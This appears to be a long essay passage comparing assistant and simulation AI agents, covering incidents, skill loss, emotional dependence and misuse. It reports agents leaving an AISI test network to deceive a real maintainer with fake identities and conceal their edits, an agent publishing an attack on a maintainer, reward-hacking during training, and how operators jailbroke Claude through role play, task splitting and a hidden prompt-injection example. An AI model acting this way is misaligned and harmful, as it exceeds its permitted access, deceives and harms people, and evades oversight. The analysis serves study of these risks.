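The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also had an incident that month. Its agents were attempting a security challenge in a simulated computer network, where a typical task is to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing network with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

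On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
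| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

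Separately, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused the accounts it left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

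AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent reason to think that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people, because AISI had assumed that safety-trained models would not need this instruction.

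It is also unclear how far the model recognised that the people were real, as AISI acknowledges in a passage of its technical paper that Willison quotes. An agent in a simulated network might treat a real maintainer as part of the exercise. So far, most of what the public knows about what happened comes from AISI. The institute declined interview requests for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though it intends to have METR do an independent review.

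The fake identities complicate the division by purpose. Each had to pass as an independent person with an opinion about some code. Smallville's residents had to be believable too, but the agent invented these characters to solve a puzzle. That purpose makes it a tool assistant, whose failures one would expect to be wrong or unwanted actions, but it tried to deceive a stranger with simulated people, which is what many fear from simulation agents. This wasn't misuse, because nobody at AISI wanted the maintainer deceived. AISI concludes from this incident, and from recent ones that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, that agents in internal testing can cause harm without anyone misusing them.

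### What a simulation agent can do

A survey replica could not have done any of this, because its harness lets it produce only text. It can still mislead a researcher or therapist who relies on its answers. A text-only companion has the same limits, except that it can persuade its user to act.

However, the limits come from the harness, not from the imitation. Isabella spread the news of her Valentine's Day party without a human instruction for each conversation, and the researchers were pleased because people take the initiative too. If someone connected her messages to a real mail server, she would send strangers invitations to a party that doesn't exist, with the same character and purpose as before.

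The two tests of assistants also support this point. In the simulation by Olieslagers and colleagues, assistants wrote to landlords and moving companies without permission, but bothered nobody because every recipient was simulated. AISI's network was also simulated, but the agents could leave it.

Overstepping can also be harder to notice in a simulation agent with tools than in an ordinary assistant. Suppose a companion that plays a jealous boyfriend has access to its user's contacts, and it messages one of her colleagues to tell him to stay away from her. She never authorised this, but it is in character, so a developer who judges the companion by its believability might count it as a success. If a booking assistant sent the same message, everyone would call it a fault.

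### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A case from February 2026 is more like the jealous boyfriend than the security tests are. An agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets anyone set up a general-purpose agent. Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the code because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners who wanted to learn.

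The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent tried to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent, generally where people had linked to its post rather than his.

It is hard to establish whether a human ordered the attack. The account's activity shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but an operator could still have sent it a message at any point.

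The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Taken literally, one sentence of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but it appears among denials and is probably a typing error.

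Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent and a human wrote it.

The operator also published the agent's persona. OpenClaw stores this in a file called SOUL.md, whose default principles include being helpful and having opinions, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). The default file also describes the agent as "becoming someone" and includes an invitation to revise the file as it learns who it is. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. It also included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information.

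Nothing in the file recommends attacking anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of tricks to get around a model's safety training. He suspects that the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent added or changed others. The operator did not know when two of the more combative instructions, on standing firm and on free speech, were added.

The persona plausibly explains why a rejected contribution led to an angry essay instead of another bug fix. A character who is brilliant and must not back down has a reason to treat a routine refusal as an insult. But this is a single case without full logs, and the operator had switched between models from several companies. Measuring the persona's effect would require repeating the episode many times on the same model, with the default file and with Rathbun's.

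Rathbun was an assistant in purpose, because it could have fixed bugs without its personality. It was able to harm Shambaugh because it had permission to publish without review. In the Undark article on the case, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi argues that permission to use a channel such as email is too vague. He would specify which messages an agent may send, to whom and for what purpose, and when it must stop and ask. Such a rule might have let Rathbun describe its own code but not write about a named person.

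### Purpose, access and character

Every agent in these incidents was designed as an assistant, as the first view predicts. But developers usually give assistants tools and confine simulation agents to text, so we can't tell from these incidents whether the agents' purpose or their access to tools was responsible. If companions routinely had mail accounts and payment cards, similar incidents might involve them too.

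Purpose does help explain the persistence. An agent that succeeds only by completing a task has a reason to keep trying when the task is impossible, whereas an accurate simulation of a tired programmer should give up. OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward them for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. This changes what counts as success, which is the starting point of the argument that purpose leads to harm.

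The second view, that autonomy and authority matter more, best predicted the security incidents. Mitchell and colleagues had warned that an agent free to write its own code might open a breach that nobody foresaw. Yet OpenAI had not given its agents permission to use the internet in these tests. Authority includes ability as well as permission, and these agents were able to do much more than they were permitted to do. An assessor who looked only at their permissions would have judged them well contained.

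Whether an agent oversteps seems to depend on the model as well as its permissions. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and the five other models in none of 44, although AISI had enabled internet access for the whole exercise. The comparison is rough, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind and some prompts were faulty.

The persona view could explain some of this. At OpenAI, some agents joined the attack and others refused, partly in response to what they had read on the board. We would expect this if a conversation can draw out different characters. Rathbun's file also fits the view.

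The attack on Hugging Face also resembles the case that would be hardest for the persona view to explain, where training rewards an agent for something its character would not do. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. This looks like the pursuit of a reward, which does not require a malicious character. On the other hand, if the model had acquired a goal that it would pursue in any role, ChatGPT's ordinary set-up should not have reduced the behaviour a hundredfold. The comparison is inconclusive because OpenAI changed both the instructions, which affect the character, and the harness.

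Someone who sets up an agent can control its access more reliably than its character. If the agent Rathbun wrote the attack unprompted and its operator would have objected, requiring approval for every blog post would have kept the attack from being published. If the operator wanted it published, the requirement would have made no difference.

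## Dependence on assistants and dependence on simulated people

An approval requirement works only if the person approving still reads the posts and can judge them. A good assistant can undermine both conditions by being right most of the time, because its user then has little reason to check the work and gets less practice at checking it. This is how people come to depend on an assistant for a skill or a judgement.

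People can also become dependent on companions and replicas through emotional attachment. Suppose a widower, Karl, talks to an artificial friend every evening. He may be as good at conversation as ever, but if the company closes the service or an update makes his friend curt, he loses a friend he cares about. The company could also take advantage of his attachment by having the friend ask him to buy a more expensive subscription.

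The two kinds of dependence differ in how replacing the system with one at least as capable would affect the user. If Ines has forgotten how to write a tactful refusal, a new assistant will serve her just as well as the old one, but Karl would be upset to lose his simulated friend even if the new one were better company.

### Learning with an assistant

The clearest evidence of skill loss comes from people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help.

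The assistant group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on debugging (working out why code fails), which people need to do when they supervise a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it did not.

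The researchers also watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
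| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and were nearly as fast as those who had the assistant write everything. But the groups were very small, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

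A larger set of experiments shows how much such choices can mislead. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people to solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some participants had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the answers. The researchers removed the sidebar without warning for the last three problems.

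In the first experiment, with 305 people after exclusions, the AI group solved 57 percent of those problems and the control group solved 74 percent. This gap probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, with 585 participants, the researchers tested everyone's skill before introducing the AI. The gap was much smaller, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the control group 77 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10 percent compared with 7 percent, but that difference could easily be chance. So the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it makes them perform worse.

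In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group, who had no AI to use. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group. Since they had not used the AI, they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though an easy test beforehand had shown no significant difference. The same may be true of some of those who asked for hints, so their score does not show that hints are harmless.

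A designer can still influence how often people ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people requested AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was no longer available.

Field data suggest that the effect also depends on who is using the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those matched to the rosters of two leading international competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a bigger shift towards that style was associated with better results without AI. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use AI to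 practise more effectively rather than those who use it to avoid practice.

None of this establishes that a whole workforce is losing skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard to find out. Experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. The experiments may also understate the effect of agents. Chatbot users have to work out what to ask, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from an agent that needs few questions from them.

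### Doctors with and without AI

Experienced people might lose their skills. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor can come to rely on this software much as people rely on an assistant, although it is neither an agent nor a language model.

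In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for detecting adenomas. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

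The details make the result less alarming. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and that the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the software arrived and in eight afterwards. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been overworked.

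A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used detection software in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the software's use, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

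| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five found them more often, and two did not change.

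The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, particularly among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

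Some evidence even suggests that AI can improve a doctor's unaided work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with detection software did better colonoscopies later. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is far from conclusive.

### Losing the ability to check

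Incident databases probably contain few cases of fading skills, because a slow loss rarely produces an event that someone would report. This is one reason La Malfa and colleagues had a language model generate possible harms from workplace agents. They gave it 2,078 tasks from an American database of occupations, and it produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from a study in which researchers tried to make agents go wrong, then sorted everything into 15 categories.

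Of the generated scenarios, 1,782 (21.3 percent) fell under "capability erosion". In 1,420 of these, workers lost the ability or habit of questioning what an agent produced, rather than forgetting how to do a task. The agent assisted a worker instead of replacing one in 97 percent of the erosion scenarios, so keeping a human involved does not prevent this risk.

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages describe what a language model wrote, not how often anything happens at work. Their prompt also told the model to consider how workers interact with agents, which made such scenarios more likely. Forty-five workers gave a sample an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5, but that rating doesn't measure how common the risks are.

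In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to handle the difficult cases while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. Her argument applies fairly strongly to people who have to approve an agent's actions.

### Four weeks of conversation

Research on attachment needs different measures, because a quiz cannot measure loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and a type of topic. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they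 were grateful for, and others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive chatbot use, and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. After the first week, average emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot establish whether talking to a chatbot caused either change. Holidays or the season, for example, might have caused them instead. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots did reduce loneliness, at least in the short term. That benefit matters to someone like Karl, and it is a reason not to treat every attachment to a companion as a harm.

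The people who spent the most time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, socialised less and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

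The random comparisons are stronger evidence, and they do not fit a simple contrast between harmless assistants and harmful companions. Fang and colleagues intended the personal topics to resemble conversations with a companion and the impersonal ones to resemble the use of an assistant. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent. The difference in loneliness was small, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. Among heavy users, those with impersonal topics showed the stronger link between time spent and dependence. (The paper's results and discussion disagree about whether these users also socialised less.)

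Fang and colleagues found that a more humanlike voice did not make people more dependent. At the same amount of use, people who used the humanlike or the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages faded with heavier use. They suggest that people who type can imagine whatever voice and personality they like best. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more compulsive use than heavy users of text.

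Participants who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent at the end, as were those who trusted the chatbot more or thought of it as a friend. The researchers measured trust and friendship only at the end, so these feelings could be a result of dependence as well as a cause.

The trial is a limited test of companion chatbots. All participants used a general assistant that they had not chosen as a friend, and most talked to it for only about five minutes a day. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. The results may therefore be weak evidence about someone who spends every evening with the same character.

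### When the person imitated is dead

Unlike the user of an invented companion, the user of a replica of a dead person is already attached to the person it imitates. If Karl talks to a replica of his dead wife, he may find it comforting to hear her jokes again, but if the service shuts down, he could feel that he has lost her again.

The AI ethicists Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) explored such risks through invented cases. In one, a company uses the voice of a user's dead grandmother to advertise food deliveries. In another, a dying mother leaves a replica for her young son, and it later gives him the impression that he will soon see her in person. In a third, a parent secretly pays for a replica to contact the children for twenty years. One of the children doesn't want the messages. Another uses the replica but finds it exhausting and feels guilty about what will happen to it, and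 the contract prevents them from ending the service.

These are thought experiments, so they don't measure how common such harms are or how many mourners find a replica helpful. They do show that one person may choose a replica that someone else has to live with. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both the person imitated and those who will use the replica, and a respectful way to retire it. They would also restrict such services to adults.

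The advertisement shows why replicas need to be considered separately from other companions. A user might ignore the same restaurant recommendation from an ordinary assistant. A replica with the grandmother's voice benefits from the trust she earned over a lifetime, so the company can exploit the user's attachment to her even if the user has only just started using the service.

### Attachment to an assistant, deference to a companion

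The same assistant can produce both kinds of dependence. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. It had not marketed GPT-4o as a companion, and GPT-5 could do most of the same work.

Some of the protesters had built working routines around GPT-4o, which a new model can disrupt even if it is more capable. Others were grieving the loss of its personality, and their grief is hard to explain if attachment is a risk only of systems built to simulate people. The persona view explains it more easily. If every assistant is a character, replacing the model may also replace someone the user has come to know. The low average scores in Fang and colleagues' trial don't count against this, since a small fraction of ChatGPT's users would still be a great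 many people.

A simulated friend can also create the kind of dependence seen with assistants. Suppose Karl starts asking his artificial friend whether to sell his house, which doctor to believe, and how to answer his daughter's angry letter. The friend can't send a message or spend money, but Karl may gradually stop making such decisions himself and lose skill at making them, in addition to being attached to the friend. Questioning the advice might also feel like distrusting a friend, which would give him a reason not to do it. The evidence on assistants makes this plausible, but neither the skill experiments nor the four-week trial measured it.

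How people use a system seems to predict harm better than the system's purpose does. Programmers with the same assistant learned very different amounts depending on whether they tried to understand the code. In the four-week trial, everyone used the same general assistant, but dependence varied with the type of conversation and especially with the time people spent using it. Self-selection affects both sets of results, so they are better evidence for prediction than for causation. A direct test would randomly assign people to a companion or an assistant, and to different amounts and kinds of use.

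A product's purpose still affects how people use it. A companion gives people a reason to come back when they have no task to finish, whereas people don't need a booking assistant again until they want another reservation. A product's purpose is also easier to know in advance than how people will use it. But a rule that covered only products sold as companions would not have applied to GPT-4o, which some people became attached to.

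An agent's autonomy affects its user's skills more than their attachment to it. An agent that completes a whole project leaves its user less to practise than one that gives hints, while a companion can become indispensable without any tools. The remedies also differ. Ines will probably keep her skill if she sometimes writes her own replies, but practice won't help Karl if his friend disappears. He needs notice of changes, a chance to say goodbye, or continued access to the old version. That access would not help someone who has stopped checking an assistant's work.

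## Misuse of assistants and misuse of imitation

Misuse is deliberate and usually harms someone other than the agent's user, whereas dependence mostly harms the user and often does so without anyone intending it. A spy who wants a company's files can use a tool assistant for labour and for a way into the company's systems. A swindler who poses as a pensioner's grandson needs a false identity and perhaps some idea of what will persuade her, and a simulation agent can supply both. But one general assistant can do either job, so it isn't obvious that dividing agents by purpose helps to prevent misuse.

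### Labour for an attacker

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

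Claude is trained to avoid harm, so the operators first had to get around this training. They used role play, claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They had also built a program that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Separate instances of Claude did these jobs, and the program kept track of the whole attack. Each job looked like routine technical work.

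Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, with five to twenty minutes of human attention. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. They gained speed and extra labor rather than new techniques, since the agents mostly used freely available security software.

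Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent deserves some caution. The company that makes the model inferred it from the pace and pattern of requests, and the report does not name any victims who could confirm it.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working has since spread to criminals and lone individuals. For example, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which counts only the users it caught on its own models. It concludes that the most dangerous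 users now stand out by how well they coordinate agents rather than by their technical skill.

### Turning someone's own assistant against them

An attacker can also hijack an assistant that already has access to what he wants, usually through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the assistant will read. Developers train models to distrust instructions from outside sources, but no current model does so reliably.

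Suppose someone sends Ines an invitation that contains a line of white text on a white background. The line instructs any assistant that reads it to find her latest bank statement and attach it to the reply. Ines can't see the line. If her assistant can open her files and send mail without asking her, it may accept the invitation and attach the statement.

This theft requires an assistant that can read private information, receive text from strangers and send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A companion can leak its user's secrets this way if it remembers them, browses the web and sends messages, but not if it only chats with her. The risk therefore depends on the agent's authority, as the second view predicts, and not on whether it performs tasks or plays a character.

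Anthropic lists prompt injection against OpenClaw, the program behind the MJ Rathbun agent, as a common method of opportunistic criminals. In one set of intrusions, attackers also stole the digital keys their victims used to access AI models. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to run AI models in attacks on other organisations.

### Borrowing a real person's identity

Fraud by impersonation is much older than AI. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to figures the US Federal Trade Commission published in March 2025. The total does not separate cases that involved AI, so it doesn't show how much machine imitation adds. In one case in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound of real people) of the company's finance chief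 and other colleagues.

A replica can keep up a conversation, whereas a prepared deepfake has trouble with unexpected questions. Anthropic found an example in an influence operation that it links to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude copy a real activist's account on the messaging service Telegram, read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. They told the model that it was now him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI. Tests of replicas suggest that acquaintances are harder to fool than strangers, but these contacts had little reason to test someone they thought they knew.

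Sexual deepfakes exploit a person's likeness to gratify or humiliate, and they are also expanding from pictures to chatbots that imitate the person. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Anne Hathaway, without permission. Many claimed to be the real person, and some produced intimate pictures on request. A former partner could build such a companion from an ordinary woman's old messages, and she might never learn of it. He would know it was not her, but he would still have made her into a sexual companion without her consent. This would wrong her without deceiving anyone, but it would damage her reputation only if other people believed that she had said the words.

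### False people who imitate nobody

AI can be used to impersonate invented people as well as real ones. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of over 20 dating apps, which a Chinese studio advertised as entirely human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for more messages after using up a limited allowance. The studio also listed real workers among the possible matches, about one for every three personas, to make video calls and follow customers on social media.

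The model's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible within a conversation. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or distress, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model stayed in character. The personas could have been legitimate companions if the customers had known what they were paying for.

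Researchers have also deceived people with invented characters. In 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum Change My View, where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them, revealed that a team from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on the forum's members. Over four months, the team posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The team also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, much as GTG-1002's operators invented a client who had agreed to a security test.

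Forum members award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their view. According to the team's draft paper, the AI's best comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for human comments. These figures are weak evidence of how much more persuasive the AI was, because the human comments were not part of a randomised comparison and the team dropped its plans to publish after the protests. The experiment is much stronger evidence that undisclosed personas can take part in a busy forum for months.

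Online surveys are also vulnerable to agents that imitate people. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered surveys in the role of an assigned person. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, and passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

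Such close polls are easy to reverse, and he didn't show that anyone had done it. But the result creates a problem for research with simulated subjects. A sociologist can knowingly commission a thousand of them, but one who pays for a thousand human respondents may get the same simulated answers without realizing it. Better simulations will make the data more useful to researchers who commission it, but also harder to detect when it is passed off as human.

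### A model of the victim

Wrongdoers can also imitate the person they want to influence. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone's mind that others build without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent. A political campaign, for example, might test arguments on simulated voters before approaching the real ones. Companies already hold much of the necessary data. The prototype in *AI YOU Town* can build a digital twin passively from a user's conversations and behaviour, although it includes a monitor for romance scams and other manipulation.

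A shadow twin becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate. If the clinic's model can predict which message would make Diego ashamed, his therapist can avoid that message, but a swindler with the same model could choose to send it. Errors in the model would protect Diego from the swindler, even though misrepresentation is the usual complaint about replicas.

The documented cases are closer to psychologically profiling people than to building full replicas of them. The operation that imitated the Iranian activist also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to profile dozens of people in Iran. In another case that Anthropic describes, an operator whose work served Chinese state interests used Claude to find people in Syria who might report on Uyghur fighters there. The operator looked for signs of money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment. Claude also played an Arabic-speaking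 expert who checked the recruiting messages for dialect and for their likely effect on the target, which comes close to rehearsing on a simulation of the victim.

It is unclear how much such knowledge helps with persuasion. The Zurich team wrote some of its comments after another model guessed the recipient's age, gender, politics and other traits from past posts. These comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for comments written without the guesses. A profile may be more useful for choosing whom to approach, and when, than for deciding what to say.

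### Persuasion without a replica

An AI can be very persuasive without imitating anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

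| Human persuaders | Change in rating compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, their effect was 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

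The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it delivered. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants also rated this slower version as more humanlike. The AI was more persuasive when it seemed less human, which is hard to explain if its persuasiveness comes from imitation.

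The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The same ability would be useful to a swindler, though persuading people to give away pennies from a bonus is very different from persuading them to send someone their savings.

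When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is less of an obstacle to a swindler than to a political campaign, because a fraud only has to work once.

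All of the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Anyone can use a general assistant to produce many arguments, but someone with a replica of a grandson could also take advantage of his grandmother's trust in him. The experiments did not test AI-generated arguments combined with that kind of trust.

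### Which safeguards help

Nearly all the fake people in these cases came from general models, not from products sold for imitation. Imitation and assistance also combine easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme in which workers used Claude to invent convincing applicants for technical jobs, and then to do the work once employers had hired them. A rule for companions and replicas would not have covered this scheme, even though the scheme depended on false identities. It is more useful to base safeguards on what the wrongdoer gets from the agent than on how its maker markets it.

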